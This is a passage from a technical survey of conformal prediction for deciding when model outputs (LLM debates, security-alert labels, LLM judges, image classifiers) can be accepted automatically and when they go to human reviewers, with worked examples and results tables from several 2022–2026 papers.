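Even that weak bound doesn't strictly apply, because the 95% guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, and the system stops at the first round that gives a single option. A question has four chances to produce a wrong single option, and in the worst case the four 5% miss rates add up to 20%. About 3.1% of the MMLU-Pro answers accepted in the first round were wrong, compared with 8.9% of those accepted later, although the later questions are probably harder too. Scoring each calibration question by its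 worst round, as KnowNo does with the steps of a robot's task, would restore the guarantee but make the sets larger.

The paper's main concern is debates that end in agreement on a wrong answer. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of the MMLU-Pro test questions, and on 469 of these (24%) they ended up agreeing on the same wrong option. Across all test questions, they finished with 4,020 unanimous answers, 586 of them wrong. Prediction sets flagged 82% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones. A plain rule that accepts an answer if its average probability is at least 0.95 flagged 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. Of the unanimous answers that got through, 4.3% were wrong with prediction sets and 4.6% with the plain rule. The plain rule also let through about 175 more correct answers. Prediction sets were hardly better at deciding what to automate, but they do give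 reviewers a list of candidate answers.

A stricter α has a different problem, because debate makes the models more confident even when they are wrong. At α = 0.01, the average set grew from round to round, often towards all ten options. The models gave the right answer almost no probability in more than 1% of calibration questions, so the cutoff had to fall until nearly every option passed. Something similar happened in law at α = 0.05, where by the last round the set kept any option with an average probability of at least about 0.3% and held 6.9 options on average. The system could act on a law question only if nine of the ten options were below that level.

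### How many cases one cutoff can automate

A probability cutoff gives a one-label prediction set only if the most likely label reaches the cutoff and the second most likely doesn't. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, Li (2026) works out how much automation this condition allows. Li's system handles alerts from software that monitors a network for attacks. A language model estimates which technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, caused each alert. If the prediction set contains exactly one technique, the system labels the alert automatically; otherwise, an analyst labels it.

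Take four alerts:

| Alert | Most likely technique | Runner-up | Cutoffs that automate the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | Above 0.05, up to 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | Above 0.20, up to 0.70 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.45 | Above 0.45, up to 0.52 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | Above 0.35, up to 0.40 |

A cutoff of 0.50 automates A, B and C but leaves D with an empty set. A cutoff of 0.38 automates A, B and D but leaves C with two labels. No cutoff automates both C and D, because it would have to be above 0.45 and no higher than 0.40. The maximum is therefore three alerts in four. Li calls this maximum the singleton capacity:

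capacity = the largest value, over all cutoffs t, of P(runner-up < t) − P(top < t)

At t = 0.50, all four runners-up and one of the top probabilities are below the cutoff, which gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The biodegradation data had the same kind of limit, since no α made more than about 40% of sets singletons. The limit disappears in two-class problems with the probability score, or if the system uses only the top probability. For example, a rule that accepts any alert with a top probability of at least 0.40 would automate all four.

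Estimating the capacity requires no labels, so a security team can do it before asking analysts to check any alerts. With 200 alerts, the estimate is within about 19 percentage points of the true value with 90% confidence. If the team needs to automate half of its alerts and the estimate is 25%, no choice of α will let it automate that many.

Capacity does not measure whether the answers are right. In an example from Li, the first of three labels is always correct. One model gives the labels probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 on every alert. It is always wrong, but its capacity is 100% because any cutoff above 0.3 and up to 0.7 automates every alert. Another model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35. It is also always wrong, but its capacity is zero because its top two labels always tie.

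Li therefore also computes the highest automation rate at which wrong automatic labels make up no more than 5% of all alerts. This calculation requires labelled data. The table shows the three combinations of model and data set with the fewest correct automatic labels.

| Data and model | Capacity | Capacity with at most 5% wrong | Conformal cutoff automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-IoT2022, Gemma-2 9B | 80.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
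| CIC-IDS-2018, Mistral 7B | 100% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Gemma-2 9B | 91.5% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

In the first two rows, the conformal cutoff already automates nearly as much as the 5% limit permits, so only a better model or a looser limit would allow more automation. In the third row, Li searched the 200 calibration alerts for a better cutoff and raised the automation rate on new alerts to 60.5%. The automated labels were wrong for 3.6% of all alerts, or about 6% of the automated ones.

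### Adding a minimum automation rate

Li tested six open language models on three data sets, with α = 0.05 and 200 calibration alerts. The 18 combinations of model and data set automated 85% of alerts on average, and the average error rate among automated alerts was 3.6%. But Gemma-2 on RT-IoT2022 automated only 9.9% of alerts, and 36.3% of those labels were wrong. This combination still met the 5% limit because its wrong automated labels made up only 3.6% of all alerts.

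To exclude such cases, Li requires a minimum automation rate. By the usual bound, the error rate among automated alerts is then at most α divided by that minimum. Because the measured automation rate is subject to chance, Li has the team run the finished system on m new alerts, which need no labels, and subtract √(ln(1/δ)/2m) from the share it automates. This gives a lower limit on the long-run automation rate, with confidence 1 − δ. At 90% confidence, the deduction is 3 percentage points with 1,288 alerts and 21 points with 26, the number available in the smallest data set. Sixteen of the 18 combinations had a lower limit of at least 50%. A 50% minimum still permits an error rate of 10% among automated alerts, twice α.

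The certificate guarantees the automation rate with 90% confidence for the cutoff in use, but it guarantees the 5% limit only on average over possible calibration sets. Li acknowledges this and leaves a joint guarantee to future work. Using Vovk's stricter level α′ would give the 5% limit the same kind of guarantee as the automation rate.

Broader labels can also make a system look more accurate. If it confuses two kinds of denial-of-service attack but reports only "denial of service", the mistake no longer counts. When Li merged detailed attack types into broad categories, the change hid only one error among 47,425 alerts at α = 0.05. The effect could be larger with the full catalogue, which has more than 600 techniques.

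### Calibrating on accepted cases

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* directly limits the miss rate among accepted cases. Suppose a user wants to accept at least 70% of cases. The exact version, like Bao and colleagues' method, applies the same cutoff to new and calibration cases. The software ranks them together by the model's confidence, accepts the top 70% and calibrates only on the accepted cases. It has to repeat the calculation for each new case.

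A second version fixes both thresholds once. It requires independent cases and adds safety margins so that the limit holds with high probability. These margins can be too large for the method to certify anything. With 1,000 calibration cases, 70% accepted, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, accepted misses may make up at most 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.047) = 3.3% of all cases. But the margin on that share is at least 4.7 points, so the method can't certify even sets that never miss.

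The experiments used images, including small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. With up to 10,000 photographs for calibration, a 70% automation rate and α = 0.10, the second version missed the true label in 9.5% to 9.6% of accepted cases. The published margins should have kept this below 8%, so the experiment may have omitted one. The accepted sets held about 2.5 labels on average, so someone would often still have to choose among them. The paper's main theorem doesn't cover the search for the thresholds that give the smallest sets.

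### Checking a sample of accepted answers

If the system needs to act on one answer, people can instead check a sample of the answers it would accept. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, do this for a workflow in which one language model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the first model revises the answer, up to a fixed number of attempts. The first answer to reach the threshold is released without review. If no answer reaches it, a person does the task. Before deployment, experts check the answers the workflow would have released on a set of pilot tasks.

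Suppose the team has chosen one acceptance rule in advance, and at least 5% of the answers it releases are wrong. The probability that n randomly chosen released answers contain no error is then at most 0.95ⁿ. For n = 58 this is 5.1%, and for n = 59 it is 4.8%. A team that checks 59 released answers and finds no error can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. If it finds errors, it needs a larger sample:

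| Errors found | Answers needed to certify an error rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 5 | 208 |

Vovk's exact method also needs at least 59 calibration cases at these settings, but it can use any cases, whereas this test needs 59 that the rule accepts. If a rule accepts a tenth of cases, getting 59 accepted ones takes about 590 labelled cases. The test is still far less demanding than the margins above. If a rule accepts 700 of 1,000 labelled cases, the test allows up to 25 errors among those 700.

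A good rule can easily fail a small test. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 59 answers has a 30% chance of containing no errors. The team also has to choose the sample size in advance, because checking more answers until the result looks good enough gives a bad rule extra chances to pass.

Trying many rules has the same effect. Cho and Sun compare 30 rules, with three score thresholds and up to ten attempts, and correct for the number of rules by splitting the permitted 10% chance of approving a bad rule among them. A single rule chosen in advance would need 45 answers without an error at that confidence level. With the correction, a rule that allows all ten attempts needs up to 88.

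Their case study used 8,495 questions about financial reports and a 5% limit on errors. The researchers corrected the benchmark's grading, then used its answers in place of expert judgments. The table compares the tested rules with simple rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Rule | Answers checked beforehand | Automation rate | Errors among released |
|---|---|---|---|
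| Tested | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Tested | 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Tested | 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| At least 0.90, three times in a row | None | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| At least 0.95, five times in a row | None | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| 1.00, three times in a row | None | 1.3% | 0% |

The rule that passed most often allows up to ten attempts at a task and releases the first answer that gets the top score of 1.00. It automates 25% of tasks. With 1,000 checked answers, it passed in 3 of 30 repetitions. In the other 27 repetitions, people would have done every task. Most of the checks went to the two looser thresholds because they release far more answers, and at most about one in eight concerned the threshold of 1.00. With 5,000 checks, the rule passed in 29 of 30 repetitions. An organisation that automates a quarter of its tasks this way needs about 20,000 further tasks to save as much effort as the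 5,000 checks took.

The number of checks needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 checks to reach their automation target reliably when the best rule's error rate was 5 points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was 1 point below. They also prove that no method can avoid growth at this rate, however it chooses which answers to check.

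On 1,676 harder questions, extra attempts made the looser rules less reliable. With a threshold of 0.90, 13.5% of answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that passed later. With a threshold of 1.00, only two of the 238 answers that passed later were wrong. But even after 800 checks, no rule passed the test for a 5% limit in any of 30 repetitions.

The debate system would fail this test too. None of the eight MMLU-Pro subjects has few enough errors to certify an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Chemistry comes closest, with about 15 errors among 446 accepted answers.

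The guarantee assumes that pilot tasks and future tasks are independent draws from the same population, and that the experts judge answers correctly. It also applies only to the exact workflow the team tested, so a new version of either model needs a new test.

### Shortlisting answers before certifying one

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, combine a prediction set with a test of this kind. They use a language model to judge which of several responses a person would prefer. Their method has two stages:

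1. On calibration questions, the software finds where the human-preferred response falls in the model's ranking, and takes the conformal cutoff of those ranks. If the cutoff is third place, the shortlist for every new question holds the model's top three responses.
2. The software measures the gap between the model's favourite and the runner-up on the shortlist. If the gap is large enough, it accepts the favourite. Otherwise it escalates the question.

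Every shortlist has the same length, so routing depends on the size of the gap instead. The software starts with the strictest required gap and relaxes it step by step, as long as an exact upper limit on the error rate stays below a level ε. This test uses only calibration questions whose shortlist contains the preferred response.

With α = ε = 0.10, Li and colleagues guarantee agreement with people on at least 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of accepted questions. The first 0.90 is marginal coverage, which may not hold among the accepted questions. They assume that a larger gap never makes the shortlist less likely to contain the preferred response, and their data support this. Without that assumption, the share of accepted questions whose shortlist misses the preferred response could be as high as α divided by the automation rate. If the method accepts 64% of questions, the guaranteed agreement would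 then fall from 81% to about 76%.

The table compares the method with a single-stage version on summaries of online posts, with ten summaries to choose from and a target of 81% agreement. Each result is an average over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Model | Agreement on all questions | Accepted, one stage | Accepted, two stages | Agreement when accepted, one stage | Agreement when accepted, two stages |
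|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 36% | 35% | 45% | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52% | 50% | 64% | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58% | 56% | 70% | 85% | 89% |

The two-stage method reached the target in 95% to 97% of splits, and the single-stage method in only 63% to 76%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of candidate summaries. With ten, the model's confidence becomes a poor guide to whether people agree with it. But the single-stage test stops at the first setting that fails, so poor confidence scores should reduce how many questions it accepts without making it miss its target more often. Chance variation in the test data explains some of the failures but probably not all.

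Escalated questions can also go to a stronger model before they reach a person. A chain of three Qwen models accepted 78% of questions, compared with 64% for the largest model alone, and the largest handled only about a quarter of the accepted ones.

### Recalibrating while the model learns

Reviewers' answers could also help improve the model, so that it needs less review later. This brings back two problems from monitoring a laboratory: reviewers see a biased selection of cases, and each update to the model makes the old calibration outdated. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both with a system called CARE, for decisions with two possible labels.

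CARE learns where the original model tends to disagree with reviewers and uses this to correct the model's predictions. It fits several versions of the correction, each without some of the reviewed cases, and calibrates each version on the cases left out, so that every label can be used for both learning and calibration. CARE also sends some cases for review at random, with known probabilities, and uses those probabilities to weight the reviewed cases, as a laboratory can with its audits. The weights are harder to calculate for CARE because its probabilities depend on earlier answers, so it calculates them by considering other orders in which the cases could have arrived. Apart from the random reviews, CARE sends a case for review when the corrected model's confidence is below a calibrated threshold.

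CARE guarantees that, at any point in the process, the probability of a wrong final decision is at most a chosen level. The proof assumes that cases are independent draws from one population and that reviewers are always right. CARE can adapt to changes in its own model and in which cases people review, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes in the population, such as those caused by a new scanner or a new kind of attack.

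Zhang and colleagues tested CARE with benchmark labels in place of human reviewers. On videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% limit, CARE needed labels for 21.7% of cases, compared with 57.1% for a method that calibrated the original model's confidence and never updated it. In a hate speech test with eight models, whose own error rates ranged from 14.5% to 44.7%, CARE needed 49% to 66% fewer labels than that method.

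As with the robots, the limit applies to the software and reviewers together. For the hazard videos, a 5% limit on all decisions permits an error rate of 6.4% among CARE's automatic decisions (0.05/0.783) and 11.7% among the other method's (0.05/0.429). If reviewers were wrong on a tenth of the cases they received, their mistakes would add 2.2 percentage points to the total error rate with CARE and 5.7 points with the other method. Those mistakes would also enter CARE's training and calibration data.

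## What reviewers do with the cases they receive

Sending cases with large prediction sets to a person makes sense only if the person does better than the model on those cases. Most of the systems so far take this for granted. The guarantee for robots assumed a helper who never makes mistakes, and the prostate study counted flagged biopsies as successes before a pathologist had seen them.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 X-rays and sends the 300 with the largest prediction sets to a radiologist, whose answer replaces the model's. Many of the 300 are blurred, so they are hard for both:

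| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top label right | 140 | 40 |
| Model's top label wrong | 40 | 80 |

The model and the radiologist are each right on 180 of the 300 X-rays. At five minutes each, the reviews take 25 hours, and the clinic ends up with no more correct diagnoses than before. Only the 40 X-rays that the model gets wrong and the radiologist gets right are worth sending, and set size can't distinguish them from the 80 that both get wrong.

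*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a model that passes cases to a second model. The best rule identifies cases where the first model is wrong and the second is right. Using only the first model's confidence works less well if the second model is a specialist or if some labels are wrong.

Whether reviewers can do better than the model depends partly on what they know. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point to many studies in which people did worse on average than statistical models that had the same information. They expect full automation to give the best decisions in such cases. A doctor who can question or examine the patient may know something the model doesn't, but organisations have few methods for checking whether they do.

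### Learning what an expert does well

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) compares deferral based on the model's confidence with deferral that also considers the expert's skill. It illustrates the confidence rule with simulated points from four overlapping groups, where deferring the 15% of points whose true label got the lowest probability makes the prediction sets for the other points smaller. But this rule needs the true labels, which are unknown for new cases, and it doesn't account for whether the expert can classify the deferred points.

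Their own method, D-CP, adapts a 2020 technique by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag. The classifier has one output for each label and another for "defer". Training rewards the "defer" output on images that the expert labels correctly, and the size of the reward controls how often the system defers. If "defer" scores highest for a new image, the expert labels it without seeing suggestions. Otherwise, the system builds a prediction set.

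The table shows results at α = 0.10 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The last column combines the expert's answers on deferred images with the model's top label on the others.

| Share deferred | Model accuracy on the rest | Average set size on the rest | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.2% | 3.75 | 65.2% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 2.81 | 70.0% |
| 20% | 73.0% | 2.36 | 72.3% |

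The expert in this test was a simulation with 70% accuracy. The figures for 20% deferral imply that it was right on about 69% of the deferred images, so images that were hard for the model were no harder than usual for the expert. Real people may find those images harder than usual.

Babbar and colleagues also present a theorem stating that if the model's average loss is lower on the cases it keeps than on all cases, the sets for those cases contain fewer wrong labels on average. In the proof, they assume that a higher average probability for the true label leads to a stricter cutoff. This doesn't follow, because the cutoff depends on the worst cases, not the average.

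Suppose there are three labels, 100 calibration cases and α = 0.10. The model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 in 50 cases, 0.5 in 42 and 0.1 in 8, and divides the remainder equally between the other two labels. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.5 to be included in the prediction set, and no set contains a wrong label. If the expert takes the 42 cases where the true label has a probability of 0.5, the average loss on the remaining 58 is lower than on all 100. But the 8 cases where it has a probability of 0.1 now make up 14% of the calibration set, so the required probability drops to 0.1 and the sets for those 8 cases each include two wrong labels.

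Sets did become smaller in all of the paper's experiments. The counterexample applies when the expert takes cases of medium difficulty and leaves the hardest ones to the model.

### Calibrating after deferral

D-CP removes the deferred cases from the calibration set before it computes the cutoff. The deferral rule comes from the training data and uses only the image, so the images the system keeps form a fixed group. Calibrating within that group gives at least 1 − α coverage without JOMI's swaps.

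Calibrating before deferral gives no such guarantee. Suppose coverage is 90% across 1,000 images and the expert takes 200 with 98% coverage. The sets for the other 800 then have only 88% coverage. If the expert instead takes 200 images with 70% coverage, the other 800 have 95%, and their sets are larger than necessary.

This argument fails if the team uses the calibration labels to choose the deferral rate. It also fails, as with the 5-day limit in intensive care, if the system defers the cases with the largest sets and those sets come from the same calibration data. Deferral also uses up calibration data, so a team that defers 20% of cases needs about 1,250 labelled cases to have 1,000 left to set the cutoff.

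As with JOMI's intervals, valid coverage doesn't make the remaining sets small enough to act on without a person.

### Choosing which expert to ask

A hospital with several experts also has to decide which of them reviews each case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) trains a system with one output for each label and one for each expert, and minimises the expected loss from the whole team's decisions. Such a system usually needs retraining when an expert joins or leaves.

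*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses the prediction set to choose which expert reviews a case. If the set has only one label, the system accepts that label. If it has more, the system compares the experts' accuracy on earlier cases where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set, and gives the new case to the most accurate expert. For example, if the set contains "melanoma" and "mole", the system chooses an expert who tells these two apart 90% of the time over one who does so 70% of the time, even if the first is 75% accurate overall and the second 85%.

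They tested this on images of seven kinds of skin lesion, with nine simulated experts. The table compares their results for one of their three models with those of the method from *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*.

| Method | Accuracy | Cases sent to an expert | Labels needed from each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81.2% | 0% | None |
| Best single expert | 80.6% | 100% | None |
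| Learned deferral, pre-trained model | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |
| Expert chosen from the set | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |

The set-based method needs about a tenth as many labels as the other method but requires expert input more than twice as often. Bary and colleagues attribute the difference in workload to the other method's additional training, which made its classifier more accurate.

The method's score can overstate an expert's accuracy because it ignores answers outside the prediction set. Suppose the set contains melanoma and mole, and an expert who sees 100 such cases labels 54 correctly, confuses the two 6 times and gives another diagnosis 40 times. The score is 54/60, or 90%, but the expert was right only 54% of the time. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same true label. If blurred melanomas are harder for everyone, an expert's accuracy on clear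 ones will overstate their accuracy on the cases that the system escalates.

The decision to defer can itself be uncertain. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) apply conformal prediction to the part of the system that makes this decision, so its output can be "defer", "don't defer" or both. They report safer decisions on tasks that include classifying images and hate speech. When the output is both, the system could, for example, abstain, or it could ask both the model and the expert and accept only an answer they agree on (consensus prediction). Fang and Nalisnick tested these two approaches on small photographs in an earlier version of the paper.

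Bary and colleagues use a set of possible diagnoses to find a suitable expert, while Fang and Nalisnick use a set of possible decisions to show when the choice between model and expert is unclear. Coverage for that choice doesn't limit how often the final diagnosis is wrong.

### What people do when they see a prediction set

Hullman and colleagues describe two common ways of using a prediction set. Some people form their own judgment and then check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the labels in the set. A set that omits the correct label is much more likely to mislead the second group.

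Babbar and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited online. In one, 30 people classified 18 photographs, with half seeing the model's top label and half seeing a prediction set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but the people who saw sets rated them as more useful (6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.4) and trusted the model more (8.0, compared with 5.9).

The other study compared ordinary sets with D-CP, using 60 people and 15 photographs. Accuracy was 67% with ordinary sets and 76% with D-CP. But Babbar and colleagues chose the photographs to highlight differences between the methods. For 12 of them, both sets contained the true label and the D-CP set was smaller. For the other three, the ordinary set omitted the true label and D-CP deferred. Ordinary sets therefore omitted the true label for 20% of the photographs, although participants read that the classifier was 90% sure.

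On those three photographs, people who saw the ordinary sets chose one of the wrong labels in the sets 93% of the time. People who saw no suggestions did better, but the reported averages imply they were right only about 28% of the time. The study is good evidence that a bad set can mislead people, but it can't show how much D-CP would help on photographs chosen at random.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, made the same criticism of the choice of photographs and drew their own test cases at random. They recruited 450 people for three tasks, with three groups of 50 per task. One group had no help, another saw the model's top three labels, and the third saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top three. Each person answered 50 or 100 questions. The last two columns show how much conformal sets raised accuracy,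 in standard deviations of the participants' scores.

| Task | Accuracy of model alone | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The accuracy gains from conformal sets were all statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

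The model alone was still more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks. Sending every emotion case to these participants would have lowered accuracy from 67% to 59%. They were members of the public, so trained specialists might do better.

Sets would also help less under size-based routing than they did in the trial, because they improved accuracy most when they contained a single label, and reviewers would see only the larger sets. People without any help were also less accurate on cases with larger sets, which suggests that many cases are hard for both people and models. To decide whether escalation is worthwhile, a team needs to compare its reviewers' accuracy with its model's on the cases it would escalate. The trial's averages don't provide that comparison.

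Reviewers may also trust large sets too much. Cresswell and colleagues told participants the average coverage, and participants chose a label from the conformal set about that often. But coverage can be lower for large sets, as it was for the ImageNet sets that missed the true label about a quarter of the time despite 95% coverage overall. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied research papers have mistaken average coverage for a statement about an individual case. Running JOMI on the escalated cases would give reviewers a coverage figure that holds on average for the cases they see.

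### Restricting experts to the set

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, require the expert to choose a label from the prediction set, so the expert doesn't decide when to trust it. The restriction helps by removing wrong options. Suppose an expert picks the right label 60% of the time, one wrong label 20% of the time and other labels 20% of the time. If the set contains only the right label and that wrong one, and the expert's relative preferences stay the same, accuracy rises to 60/80, or 75%.

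But when the set misses the truth, the expert has to give a wrong answer. If all the other sets are like the one above and α = 0.05, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 75%, or about 71%, which is still better than 60%. A better expert gains less from the restriction. Someone who, unaided, picks the right label 90% of the time and the wrong label left in the set 5% of the time would reach 90/95 on sets that contain the truth. Overall accuracy would then be 0.95 × 90/95, or 90%, the same as without the restriction.

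Straitouri and colleagues search for the α that gives a particular expert the highest accuracy. Better experts need a smaller α and so get larger sets. In simulations with ten labels, an expert and a classifier, each with 70% accuracy alone, reached 87% together. On a set of real photographs, an expert's estimated accuracy rose from 94.7% to about 99%, while the classifiers alone reached 92.8% to 96.4%.

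These tests simulated experts' choices, and no real experts used the system. The researchers took people's typical mistakes from earlier data and assumed that removing some options doesn't change how people choose among the rest. The gains remained even when the simulated choices departed greatly from this assumption, but they still depend on a model of how people behave.

A singleton leaves the expert no choice, so the system has in effect automated that case even though a person enters the answer. A hospital that used this design would still have to check the error rate among singletons and would need a way for experts to override a set they can see is wrong. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, but they estimate accuracy assuming that experts follow the restriction.

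### Groups that get larger sets

If a model is less accurate for some groups of people, their cases usually get larger sets and go to reviewers more often. A common remedy is to calibrate separately for each group so that all groups have the same coverage. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether this makes people's decisions fairer.

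They recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming the occupation of someone in a photograph, naming an occupation from a short biography, and recognising emotion in speech. For each task, 50 people had no help, and three other groups of 50 each saw a different kind of set. Each person answered 50 questions. The groups in the table are the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants. Each figure is an odds ratio compared with no help, so a figure above 1 means that sets improved accuracy. For someone who is right half the time without help, a ratio of 1.34 means that accuracy rises to 57% with sets, and 0.91 means that it falls to 48%.

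| Task | Group | Ordinary conformal sets | Sets calibrated by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Middle-aged | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | Age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Speech | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Speech | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Ordinary sets helped some groups more than others in two of the three tasks, and calibrating by group widened the gap in all three. The apparent harm to the older and unknown groups was not statistically significant.

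The likely reason is the difference in set size between groups. In the photograph task, calibrating by group cut the largest difference in coverage from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Across the experiments, gaps in accuracy followed differences in set size and in the share of singletons, and showed no clear relation to differences in coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set sizes or the share of singletons instead of coverage.

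In their trials, a person saw every set. If a system accepts singletons without review, equalising the share of singletons across groups means escalating the same proportion of each group. This can increase the number of unreviewed errors in the group for which the model is less accurate. The table shows an invented two-class problem with 1,000 cases in each group and no empty sets.

| Aim | Group | α | Escalated | Accepted | Errors among accepted |
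|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | Easier | 0.10 | 20% | 800 | 100 (12.5%) |
| Equal coverage | Harder | 0.10 | 60% | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| Equal escalation | Easier | 0.05 | 40% | 600 | 50 (8.3%) |
| Equal escalation | Harder | 0.18 | 40% | 600 | 180 (30%) |

With equal coverage, the harder group's cases go to reviewers three times as often, which could mean longer waits for a loan or a diagnosis. Equal escalation removes that difference, but the model then decides another 200 of the harder group's cases and gets 80 of them wrong. Reviewing those 200 cases makes the group's decisions more accurate only if reviewers get fewer than 80 wrong. If reviewers make as many errors as the model, the group waits longer for decisions that are no more accurate.
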